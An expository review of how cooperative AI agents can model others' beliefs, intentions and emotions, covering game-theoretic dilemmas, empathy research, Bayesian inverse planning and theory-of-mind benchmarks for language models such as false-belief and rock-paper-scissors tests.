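# Perspective-Taking, Intention Modelling and Emotional Signals in Cooperative Artificial Agents

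## Background: what an agent must know about others to cooperate

Cooperative artificial agents are computer systems that choose actions to achieve goals and whose success depends in part on what people or other systems do. Examples include a kitchen robot, a program that negotiates a delivery date with another firm's program, and a language model that answers its owner's email. Such a system does better if it can estimate what the others know, what they intend and how they feel about what has just happened. Psychologists, game theorists and computer scientists have studied how people make these estimates, how a machine could make them, and whether an agent that understands others also cooperates with them. To cooperate is to act so that the joint outcome is better for the parties than if each had considered only its own interests.

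Consider a robot that loads the dishwasher while its owner, Ana, talks on the phone. The robot puts a blue plate in the rack. Ana takes it out, sets it on the counter and goes on talking. The robot puts the plate back, and Ana frowns.

Ana may want to wash the plate by hand or use it for the leftovers, or she may have moved it without thinking while she reached for a glass. The robot has to infer her intention, the plan she has settled on, from a movement that fits several plans. Her frown is an affective signal, an observable sign of emotion, and it gives the robot more evidence. People tend to frown at events that go against what they want, so a frown at the plate makes it less likely that she moved it by accident. Even if the robot infers all of this correctly, it has no reason to leave the plate alone unless something in its own goals makes Ana's wishes count. A robot whose only goal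 was an empty counter could work out what she wanted and still load the plate as soon as she left the room.

What Ana is trying to do, what her reaction reveals and why the robot should care are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) object that people often conflate two of them: whether an agent can predict its partner, and whether the partner's outcomes count in the agent's own objective.

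### Coordination and social dilemmas

How much it matters that an agent cares about others depends on how far their interests align. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda from Oxford and the AI company DeepMind, places every situation on a line. The line runs from games of pure common interest, where whatever is better for one party is better for the others, to games of pure conflict, where one party's gain is always another's loss. Mixed-motive games lie in between. Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two moves each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have at least some interest in common.

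When the parties' interests agree, they face a coordination problem and may lack only knowledge. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with two researchers who each choose between problem C and problem D. The column player wants to work on C whatever the row player chooses. The row player is content with either problem as long as they work on it together. If both choose C, each gets 1, the best result for both. The row player also gets 1 if both choose D, but gets −0.1 for choosing C when the other chooses D, and 0 for choosing D when the other chooses C.

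Now suppose the row player doesn't know the colleague's tastes and guesses that either choice is equally likely. The expected payoff is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.45 for C and 0.5 for D. The row player picks D, the colleague picks C, and they end up working apart, with payoffs of 0 and 0.5. Neither was selfish. They failed to coordinate because the row player lacked one fact about the colleague's preferences, and supplying it would fix the problem.

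In some coordination problems, agents need more than knowledge of each other's payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but each is safer hunting hares if the other might not turn up. Both may know all the payoffs and still settle for hares, so they have to talk.

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if none cooperates. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Their payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

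| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A scores more by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B. So two players who each try to maximize their own score get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

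However accurately A predicts B's move, defecting earns A more in a single round. Let p be the probability that B cooperates. Cooperating then earns A an average of 3p, while defecting earns 5p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 1 + 4p. The advantage of defecting is therefore 1 + p, which is never less than one point and grows as A becomes surer that B will cooperate. In the researchers' game, by contrast, a correct prediction was enough to solve the problem. Repeated play can change this result, because B can answer defection with defection. So can a binding promise by one player to cooperate if and only if the other does, or A giving some weight to B's payoff as well as its own.

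Ana and her robot have almost entirely the same interests, provided the robot's job is to do what she wants. Two robots in a shared flat, each belonging to a different tenant and trying to save its own battery, face a social dilemma over the washing-up, even if each understands that the other would like it to do the dishes.

### Theory of mind and the parts of empathy

To read Ana, the robot needs a theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to use these to predict their behaviour. The term comes from a paper on chimpanzees by the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978). They called it a theory because nobody can observe another's mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about those states can be used to predict what the other will do.

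Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her videotapes of a caged man struggling to reach bananas, stopped the tape, and let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They took this to mean that she saw the man as wanting the bananas and knowing how to get them, though they granted that familiarity with similar sequences of events could explain this first result.

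A later test in the same paper is relevant to caring. Premack and Woodruff filmed the problems again with two actors, Keith, who was Sarah's favourite trainer, and a man they call Bill, for whom she had shown no affection. This time Sarah chose between a photograph of a good outcome and one of a bad outcome, usually a mishap such as the actor falling over the box. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith and twice out of eight for Bill.

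The natural interpretation is that Sarah understood both men's problems and wished only one of them well. She liked some of the photographs for their own sake, but when Premack and Woodruff roughly controlled for this, she still chose a bad outcome for Bill in ten of twelve trials, and in nine of those ten the outcome matched the problem on the tape. They could not rule out that she simply thought Bill was clumsy, and they added that choosing a picture of an accident is very different from causing one. Although the evidence comes from one animal and a handful of trials, it illustrates how the same understanding could serve goodwill or ill will.

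We would ordinarily say that Sarah had empathy for Keith and none for Bill. *Strategic Regulation of Empathy*, Weisz and Cikara's review of the psychology, divides empathy into three components. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another thinks or feels. Affective empathy is coming to feel an emotion like the other's. Empathic concern is caring about the other's good for its own sake, which shows as a wish to help.

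Weisz and Cikara give the example of a parent whose daughter is upset because she cannot have a second bowl of ice cream. The parent understands her distress and wants to cheer her up, but hardly shares it. Adding other relatives to the example further separates shared feeling, understanding and concern. A baby who hears the girl crying and starts to cry too, without knowing why, has only the shared feeling. An older brother who knows exactly why she is crying and waves his own bowl at her has only the understanding. A cheerful grandfather who sees her tears and wants to help, without knowing what is wrong, has little besides concern, although he must at least recognise that she is unhappy.

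*How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* describes infants who cry at other babies' distress as showing emotion contagion, which is more primitive than empathy proper because it does not require telling one's own feelings from another's.

For the older brother there is clinical evidence. Jones, Happé and colleagues (2010), in *Feeling, caring, knowing*, compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16, among them 21 with psychopathic tendencies and 21 with autism. In one task the boys followed a story about hidden chocolate and had to work out where each character believed it was. In another they rated how much they would care if an act of aggression made their victim feel bad. The boys with psychopathic tendencies reported caring less about victims than the comparison group did, but their scores for working out others' thoughts were not significantly different. (With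 groups of this size a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, so the result falls short of proving equal ability.)

Jones and colleagues found the reverse pattern in the autistic boys, who had trouble working out what others were thinking but reported ordinary concern for victims. This pattern is less well established. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (2026) notes that some studies find reduced emotional empathy in autism while others find ordinary or raised levels, perhaps because researchers measure different things under that name.

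The components can also have opposite effects. Weisz and Cikara describe an experiment on a hypothetical sale in which the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum. Taking the other side's perspective helped people find a deal and do well out of it, but empathic concern made them do worse.

Although the components of empathy are distinct, they usually occur together in people. Depow, Francis and Inzlicht (2021), in *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, sent 246 American adults short surveys seven times a day for a week and found that sharing an emotion, taking a perspective and feeling compassion typically occurred together. The participants were reporting on themselves and had been taught the definitions beforehand, but the finding matches common experience. When a friend sees that you are hurt, you expect some sympathy. We have no such grounds for expecting this of a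 machine, because a robot could have an excellent model of Ana's moods without having any goal that concerns her.

### From behaviour to mental states

Return to the blue plate. The robot can weigh its explanations with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that Ana wants the plate kept out of the dishwasher, and N the hypothesis that she moved it without thinking. For a piece of evidence E, the rule in its odds form is:

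P(H | E) / P(N | E) = [P(H) / P(N)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | N)]

The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if N is true.

The update can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose Ana often moves things absent-mindedly, so the robot starts with odds of 1 to 4 for H over N. It puts the plate back and she frowns. The chance of a frown might be 0.6 if she wanted the plate out and 0.1 if she did not care about it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, and the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60 per cent for H. Then she takes the plate out again. If that is eight times as likely under H as under N, given that she has already frowned, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92 per cent.

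The robot should weigh Ana's frown by its likelihood ratio. If she had just heard bad news on the phone, she would have been about as likely to frown under either hypothesis, so the ratio would be close to 1 and the robot should have learned almost nothing from her face. More frowns would not settle every question. Hand-washing and leftovers both predict what she did, so the robot would have to wait for other evidence or ask her.

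The likelihoods come from a generative model, which describes how mental states produce behaviour. Given what someone wants and believes, the model gives the probability of each thing she might do. Bayes' rule inverts the model to give the probability of each combination of wants and beliefs, given what she did. Researchers call this inverse planning when the evidence is a person's actions, and reverse appraisal when it is an emotional reaction to an event.

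Albarracin and colleagues built a small model of this kind for agents that play the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, with the payoffs in the table above. In the simplest version, an agent assumes that its partner chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × the partner's expected payoff from that move). The partner chooses at random when β is zero and almost always takes the option with the higher expected payoff when β is high. If the partner thinks its opponent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, its expected payoff is 3 for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating, so with β at 1 the agent should expect defection at odds of about 4.5 to 1.

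In a second version, the agent does not know what kind of partner it has and must infer this from the partner's moves. It considers many candidate descriptions, which differ in how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how reliably it chooses and how much it cares about others. After each round, the agent uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards the candidates under which the observed move was more probable.

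An inference of this sort is limited by its model, because an explanation the designer left out can never gain probability. People also act on habits and mistakes that a simple model omits. Dafoe and colleagues note that programs that learn preferences from behaviour often need a lot of built-in prior knowledge before their conclusions are useful.

### The subject in AI research

Dafoe and colleagues list four capabilities needed for cooperation: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. An agent has understanding, in their sense, if it adequately takes into account the consequences of actions, the behaviour of others, or the causes of that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. This definition is broader than theory of mind. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It meets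 the definition because it is well adapted to how others are likely to respond, although it does not model anyone's mind. Their account of understanding covers the world, behaviour, preferences and beliefs about beliefs, but has no separate heading for emotion.

In 2020, much of the best-known work on game-playing programs concerned chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's win is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. By a rough keyword count from that year, games of pure conflict received 10 to 15 per cent of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

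*Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a 2022 review, found that AI researchers had modelled separate components of theory of mind rather than the whole ability, perhaps because the components are easier to model. The review also describes an experiment in which infants aged 12 to 18 months watched an adult who had not noticed her marker roll off the table. When she began to search for it, the infants pointed to it or fetched it. To do so, an infant has to guess what she is looking for, recognise that she did not see it fall, and be willing to help.

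Agents need these abilities in practice when they deal with parties other than their owners. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its principal (the person it acts for) wants from the "horizontal" problem of getting several principals, or their machines, to work together. Their examples include cars that must judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has seen them, and an email assistant as capable as a human one. They expected people to leave more and more of this cooperation to their machines. Language models that can send messages and make bookings have since made this an ordinary software problem. If two such assistants are arranging a meeting and one reports that its owner is free only on Thursday, the other has to judge whether this reflects a fixed commitment, a mild preference or an opening bid.

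## Perspective-taking: representing what another sees, knows and believes

Perspective-taking means working out what a situation looks like from another's position, or what someone in that position knows about it. For example, when an assistant reports that its owner is free only on Thursday, it matters whether the assistant had received the message moving the meeting online before it wrote. The term covers several abilities, and a machine can have one without the others.

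Ana and her robot are on opposite sides of a kitchen counter. A cereal box stands between Ana and the blue plate, so the robot can see the plate and she cannot. The robot only has to check whether anything blocks a straight line from her eyes to the plate to know this. If she asks for the mug on the left, the robot also has to know how the counter looks to her, because her left is its right. That takes more work, since the robot has to turn the whole layout around.

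What Ana knows differs from what she can see. She can't see into the closed dishwasher, but she knows the plates are clean because the robot told her ten minutes ago that the cycle had finished. To track what she knows, the robot needs a history of what she has watched and what others have told her, not just her present position.

Ana can also be wrong. While she is out of the room, her son moves the leftovers from the fridge to the freezer. If she had never known where they were, she would ask or look around. But she believes they are still in the fridge, so she walks straight to it and has no reason to ask. A helpful robot has to notice her mistake and tell her without being asked.

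### The false-belief test

Wimmer and Perner introduced a test of the ability to represent what another believes in 1983. The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith published in 1985. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave, after which Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

| Event | Where the marble is | Where Sally believes it is |
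|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in her basket | basket | basket |
| Sally leaves the room | basket | basket |
| Anne moves the marble to a box | box | basket |
| Sally comes back | box | basket |

The right answer is the basket. To get there by reasoning about Sally, the child has to keep the two columns separate and change Sally's only when Sally sees something happen or someone tells her about it. A computer can apply the same rule. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called ExploreToM that writes such stories and records what each character believes after every event. In one story, Beth salts an apple while Anne is in the kitchen, then leaves and texts Charles about it. Anne knows about the salt because she was there, and Charles knows because of the text.

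False belief is the hard case because it is the only one in which Sally's belief about where the marble is differs from where it actually is. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child with no idea that people have beliefs could still pass by saying where the marble is, so a correct answer about a true belief is weak evidence that the child understands beliefs. When Sally is mistaken, the child has to set aside their own knowledge and answer from what Sally believes. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reports that theory-of-mind abilities appear in children at around three to four years.

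A subject can pass the Sally-Anne test without considering what Sally believes. A guess between the two containers is right half the time, and the rule "name the place where the object started" gives the right answer. Few small children have learned that rule, but a language model might have, because its training data includes many retellings of the story.

### Beliefs about beliefs

People also have beliefs about each other's beliefs, and these can change what they should do. Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben have agreed to meet at the north door of a station. Ana then texts him that the south door would be better. Ben reads the text, but his phone dies before it can confirm delivery, and he knows that Ana's screen still shows the message as unsent. If Ben considers only what Ana wants, he will go to the south door, which he also prefers, and miss her. Ana believes that Ben still expects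 to meet at the north door, so she will go there, and he should too.

The same thing happens between opponents. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used the inspection game, in which an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the employee earns a point by shirking when there is no inspection, or by working when there is one. The employer inspects whenever he thinks shirking is more likely than work. Let s be his estimate of the chance that she shirks. Both see the result of each round, and he then corrects his estimate:

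new s = s + η × (outcome − s)

The outcome is 1 if she shirked and 0 if she worked, and η sets how strongly he reacts to the latest round. Suppose she has worked for so long that his estimate, s, has fallen to 0.1, and η is 0.5. She shirks once, he does not inspect, and she earns a point. His estimate is now 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. An employee who only counts past inspections shirks again because there have been none for a long time, while one who considers what the employer now believes about her expects an inspection and works.

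People seem to reason in this second way. Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to the choices of 67 people over 150 rounds. The best-fitting model was one in which players consider how their own moves affect the opponent. It fitted only modestly better than a model with no learning, by a little over twice the standard error.

Each further level of nested belief multiplies the possibilities an agent must consider. If Ana's keys could be in any of five rooms, a robot must consider five possibilities for where she thinks they are. If it must also track where she thinks Ben thinks they are, there are 25 combinations, and one more level makes 125. Errors also accumulate: an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time at each level, with independent errors, is right at all three levels only about 73 per cent of the time.

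Deeper reasoning can also lead to the wrong move. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has been playing rock. The obvious response is paper. If the opponent expects paper and switches to scissors, the best response is rock, and if the opponent expects rock and plays paper, the best response is scissors. But a player who reasons this far and plays scissors loses to an opponent who just keeps playing rock. An agent does best by reasoning one level deeper than its opponent, so it has to estimate how deeply the opponent is reasoning.

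### Language models and the dispute up to 2024

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind might have emerged in large language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks for him, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

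The comparison with children is less reliable than it seems. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) credits Kosinski with finding that GPT-3.5 performed at the level of a nine-year-old, with 93 per cent correct, and GPT-4 at the level of a six- or seven-year-old. It would be surprising if GPT-4, the newer and stronger model, did worse on the same test. The figures probably come from different versions of his paper, which he first posted in 2023 and published in 2024, and a stricter test would explain the drop.

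Tomer Ullman replied in 2023 by slightly changing the stories so that the character no longer had a false belief. In one standard task, someone finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model is asked what she believes is inside. In an altered version, the bag is transparent, so she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original and then gave the same answer to the altered version, where it was wrong.

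The altered story is a better test of belief tracking than the standard one. A model that tracks beliefs will probably pass the standard story, but so will a model that has only learned how such stories usually go. The likelihood ratio for a pass is therefore close to one, so a pass is weak evidence. Only the first model is likely to pass the altered story. Failing it is not conclusive, since a model might track beliefs but overlook the fact that people can see through clear plastic. But people rarely make that mistake, and a robot that made it would be a poor judge of what Ana knows.

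Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same tests of false beliefs, indirect requests, irony and faux pas (remarks that offend because the speaker doesn't know something). According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony and other non-literal language. Cuzzolin notes that Llama 2, a weaker model, beat people only on faux pas.

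In the same year, Sclar and colleagues used a program, ExploreToM, to search for the stories that were hardest for models. In some settings, GPT-4o answered only 9 per cent correctly. That figure comes from stories chosen for their difficulty, and Kosinski's comes from the most familiar kind of story, so neither is an average over the situations an assistant would meet.

### More tests of question-answering

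DynToM, a benchmark from 2025, contains 78,100 questions about how people's mental states change over a series of connected scenes. Cuzzolin reports that models scored on average 44.7 per cent below people, and did particularly badly when a character's state of mind shifted from one scene to the next.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapted a much larger set of tests from psychology and added some new ones, for a total of 46 kinds of task and 8,513 items in Chinese and English. It tested 22 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. The Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while the best models of late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80 per cent. On the types of task used in earlier benchmarks, 90 to 100 per cent of answers were correct for most items. Scores were still about 15 per cent lower on second-order false beliefs than on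 first-order ones.

The models did worst on perception, meaning what another person can observe and how things look from where they are, with a median accuracy of about 20 per cent. Blind guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the models were probably not guessing. They may have been answering from the wrong viewpoint, like a child who says that Sally will look in the box, although Tong and colleagues do not establish this. Scores were near the ceiling on questions about emotion, desire and non-literal language such as irony, which children master late.

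Three features of the test limit what these scores show. The models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, also generated many of the items from the researchers' examples, which experts then checked. Trained annotators set the correct answers, so there is no separate human score for comparison, and a score of 80 per cent means that a model agreed with the annotators in four cases out of five.

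### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In all of these tests, a model answers questions about somebody else's mind. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong thing to measure in an agent that has to act. They call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others functional theory of mind. In people the two normally go together, so nobody thinks to test the second separately. For example, someone who is sure that an opponent will play rock will play paper.

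Riemer and colleagues define both mathematically. Over T rounds, let a be the partner's actual moves and â the predicted ones. The literal loss is

D(φ(a), φ(â))

where φ translates the moves into whatever the tester is interested in, such as intentions or emotions, and D measures how far apart the results are. In their experiments this is simply the percentage of moves that the model got wrong. The functional measure is regret, the reward that an agent gave up by not playing the best response to its partner:

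Δ = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t and r\*ₜ is what the best possible policy would have earned.

Models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against constant rock, the best policy earns 1 per round and random play earns 0 on average. Regret is the gap between the best policy's score and the model's, so a regret near 1 per round means that the model did about as well as random play. A simple program that stores past results in a table and predicts by counting earlier moves served as a comparison.

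| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Table-based program | 97.4% | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 63.7% | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played at about chance level. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. Random play is defensible against an unknown and clever opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it misses easy wins against someone who has played rock fifty times in a row.

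Better predictions did not solve the problem. When Riemer and colleagues gave a later model, Llama 3 70B, its partner's actual next move, the model failed to use this information, and its regret was still 0.238, almost three times that of the table-based program. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates this failure to a wider gap between knowing and doing in such systems.

DeepSeek-R1, which learned to write out its reasoning before answering, shows the reverse pattern. It played better than the table-based program against a constant partner but predicted that partner much less accurately. Its play was less reliable when the partner's moves depended on its own, and against tit-for-tat-style partners it did worse than the program in two games out of three. These models are all small or old by now, so we can infer little about current ones from these results. Still, a good score on play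 does not guarantee a good score on prediction, or vice versa.

Some question-and-answer tests now cover part of the gap. In SimpleToM, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket without knowing that the contents are mouldy. Separate questions cover whether she is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. A model that answers that she is unaware but predicts that she will complain has not applied its first answer to the second. DialToM (2026) similarly separates reading a conversation's participants correctly from forecasting how the conversation will continue. Neither test requires the model to act itself.

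### Recent models that have to act

Slater and colleagues turned the false-belief test into a planning task, in which the model has to give a character a false belief rather than predict where Sally will look. For example, to make Olivia believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby, the model would bring her into the kitchen, let her see the machine, send her out, and only then move it to the lobby. The characters obey every instruction and do nothing on their own.

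Slater and colleagues placed each of 120 goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, to make 600 tasks, 440 of which involved a false belief. They also wrote an ordinary version of every task, with a finished story and questions about it, and a model had to answer all of the questions correctly to pass. The pass rates on the false-belief tasks, calculated from their counts, were as follows.

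| Model | Answering questions | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

Three of these models clearly show the gap that Riemer and colleagues described. GPT-5 does not, but its results for acting and answering still differed on individual tasks. It passed 74 tasks by acting while failing the corresponding questions, and on 62 others it answered the questions correctly but failed when acting.

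Forty people also did fifteen of the acting tasks each. They scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but not significantly higher than Sonnet. The comparison is rough because the people had first passed two easy versions and used a click-and-drag display, while the models worked in text. For both people and models, false beliefs were harder to create than true ones. Showing Olivia the machine is enough to give her a true belief, but to give her a false one, the planner also has to control what she does not see.

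Because the characters never respond, these tasks don't show whether a model can adapt to a partner. Sohail and colleagues tested this more directly. In the inspection game, people earned an average of 0.545 points per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 earned 0.371 and a DeepSeek chat model earned 0.359. The DeepSeek model worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds and shirked in the rest, however often the employer inspected.

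When Sohail and colleagues asked the weaker models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own, all of them scored higher, and GPT-4.1 matched human performance. The improvement cannot all have come from reminding the models to use what they already understood about the opponent, because the DeepSeek model's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse than chance. At least part of the improvement probably occurred because the new instruction stopped the models from making the same move every time.

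Their version of rock-paper-scissors tested whether players could reason to the right depth. Players faced computer opponents that reasoned at one of three levels, for 40 rounds each, and the models saw neutral letters instead of move names. The 172 human players scored slightly lower against opponents that reasoned more deeply. GPT-5 outscored people at every level and did better against the deeper opponents. People had three seconds per move, while GPT-5 could reason at length, so extra thinking time may explain part of its lead. Both games also reward outguessing an opponent, so they don't show whether GPT-5 would use the same skill to cooperate.

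### Whether the scores show a real ability

Those who read the scores as real ability have a good explanation of where it could come from. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports the argument that nobody can use language very well without a model of whatever produces it. What people say depends on what they believe and want. A system continuing a story about Sally will predict the next sentence better if it tracks what she has seen, and training rewards better prediction. On this view, we should expect large models to have learned something about minds.

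They can add that much of the evidence against them is out of date. GPT-3.5 was the model that failed Ullman's altered tests, and Llama 2 and its contemporaries were the models that predicted rock and played at random. GPT-5 can plan a sequence of moves that leaves someone with a false belief, and it can adjust to an opponent who is adjusting to it. It could not do this just by recalling memorised stories. On this view, it also does not matter whether the system contains anything like a human theory of other minds. Riemer and colleagues criticise the tests, but they agree that an ability should be defined by the problem it solves, leaving open how the system solves it.

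This reply rebuts the claim that language models only repeat familiar plots, but it doesn't show that they have one general ability of the kind people have. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may rely on shortcuts. Its pass rate on false-belief tasks varied more across the five settings than people's did, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points compared with about 2. The difference is small, but the tasks had the same logic in every setting, so the rate should not have varied. The very low scores on perception in *CogToM* are harder to dismiss, although they cover many older models as well as recent ones.

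How much this unevenness matters depends on how one defines theory of mind. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop in Singapore, report the psychologist Geoff Bird's view that its core is generalisation across contexts within the same individual. They also observe that cognitive scientists treat a bias as a clue to how a mind works, while engineers treat it as a fault to remove. One workshop paper was about the curse of knowledge, people's tendency to overestimate how much of their own knowledge others share. Its title asks whether a language model without this bias has a perfect theory of mind or lacks something human. Not having the bias would help an assistant that has to explain a form to a stranger.

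### A formal definition

Cuzzolin offers a definition against which one can check such claims. A machine theory of mind, in his account, is a process f that learns from experience and assigns to each agent, or class of agents, a model m. The model takes a description of the surroundings, e, and returns a set of insights, o, about the agent:

f: agents → models, m: e → o

In the Sally-Anne test, e is the scene in the room, and o contains the statements that Sally believes the marble is in the basket and that she will look there. The process f lets the observer have a different model for Sally than for Anne, and revise each model after watching longer.

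Taken alone, this definition is too broad. The prediction part of the table-based program in Riemer's experiments counts a partner's past moves and forecasts the next one. It meets the definition because it learns a model of a particular agent and returns an insight about it, but hardly anyone would credit it with a theory of mind. A more serious problem is that the definition doesn't require an agent to use its insights. Llama 2 forecast its partner's moves almost perfectly and then played at random. Cuzzolin adds this requirement only later, in a broader design for such systems, where one of the agent's goals can be to interact well with others.

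He also lists eight principles that a machine theory of mind should satisfy, and it is mainly these that exclude trivial cases. One is that the system can handle beliefs about beliefs. GPT-5 arguably meets this principle, given its results against the deepest opponents in rock-paper-scissors. Another is that the system can provide many kinds of insight, including into intentions and feelings. Current models are good in some of these areas and poor in others. A third is that the system keeps learning about others throughout its lifetime. As Riemer and colleagues point out, most language model services do not retrain the model for each user, so the system adapts only within the current conversation.

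Some of the principles probably don't belong in a definition of theory of mind. Someone with severe amnesia cannot form lasting new memories of people, but may still understand that Sally will look in the basket. Lifelong learning makes for a better partner, but it seems too much to require for having a theory of mind at all. Cuzzolin also requires that a machine begin by simulating others with its own reasoning, as children are thought to do. This prescribes a method, which Riemer and colleagues say a definition should leave open.

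Two more of the principles are that a machine should represent how uncertain it is about another's mind, and that it should look for more evidence when what it has is ambiguous. They are useful mainly because they identify abilities that none of these tests measures. In Cuzzolin's example, a friend taps nervously on the table and may be bored or worried, so one asks a careful question to find out. Similarly, a robot that does not know whether Ana has heard about the leftovers could ask her. The multiple-choice items in *CogToM* have exactly one right answer and no way to ask for more information, and the characters in Slater's rooms never speak.

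## Intention: inferring what another is trying to do

A robot can know everything Ana sees and believes and still not know what she is trying to do. She stands at the open fridge, knowing it holds eggs and milk, and she may have come for either. The robot still has to work out her intention, the plan she has settled on. An intention is easy to confuse with a wish, a goal, predictable behaviour or a result, because these tend to occur together in ordinary life.

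They come apart when something goes wrong. Ana reaches for her phone and knocks a glass off the counter. Then she tries to twist the lid off a jar, and it doesn't budge. Nobody intended the broken glass, and she did intend to open the jar that is still closed. A robot that read intentions off results would conclude that Ana wanted the glass broken and had no interest in the jar, so it would put the jar away. (The difference also matters in a repeated social dilemma, where a player who mistakes a slip for a betrayal may start a feud.)

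Predicting what Ana will do isn't enough to infer her intention either. The robot may know that she will sneeze when she opens the pepper, but she has no plan to sneeze. She can also have a goal without a plan. She may have had learning Italian as a goal for years and still intend to do nothing about it this week.

### Intentions as plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman separates intentions from desires by asking which combinations are rational. In his example, he wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but he knows he can't do both. It would be irrational to intend both, though not to want both. Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that this is because people settle on plans to coordinate what they do, over time and with each other, and a plan that nobody could carry out is useless for this. If Ana intends to cook at seven, she can shop beforehand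 and Ben can arrive hungry, but neither can plan around her merely wanting to cook.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises Bratman's later account, in which an intention controls what someone does, tends to persist without being reconsidered, and gives them a starting point for planning further steps. These features also help an onlooker predict what the person will do. If Ana has decided to make an omelette, the robot can expect her to look for a pan, and to carry on even if she thinks of a slightly more tempting dinner.

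The encyclopedia discusses two cases that are harder than the glass and the jar. In the first, a man intends to shake as a signal to an accomplice, and the intention makes him so nervous that he starts shaking. His intention caused the shaking he planned, but he did not shake intentionally. In the second, a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. On the encyclopedia's account, he poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants to harm them. To predict what he will do next, an observer has to distinguish what he does intentionally from what he intends. If the water became clean again, he would pump just as readily, whereas someone who intended to kill the people in the house would look for more poison.

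Bratman adds a case in which he hedges by playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to guide a missile into a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. If he hits the first, he does so intentionally, because he was trying to and it took skill. But if that means he intended to hit it, he must equally have intended to hit the second, and he would have had two intentions that he knew were incompatible. That would be irrational, yet trying for both was sensible, so Bratman concludes that one can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. Similarly, if Ana applies for two flats, filling in the first form does not show that she intends to rent that flat, so a robot that sees her do it should not yet book a moving van.

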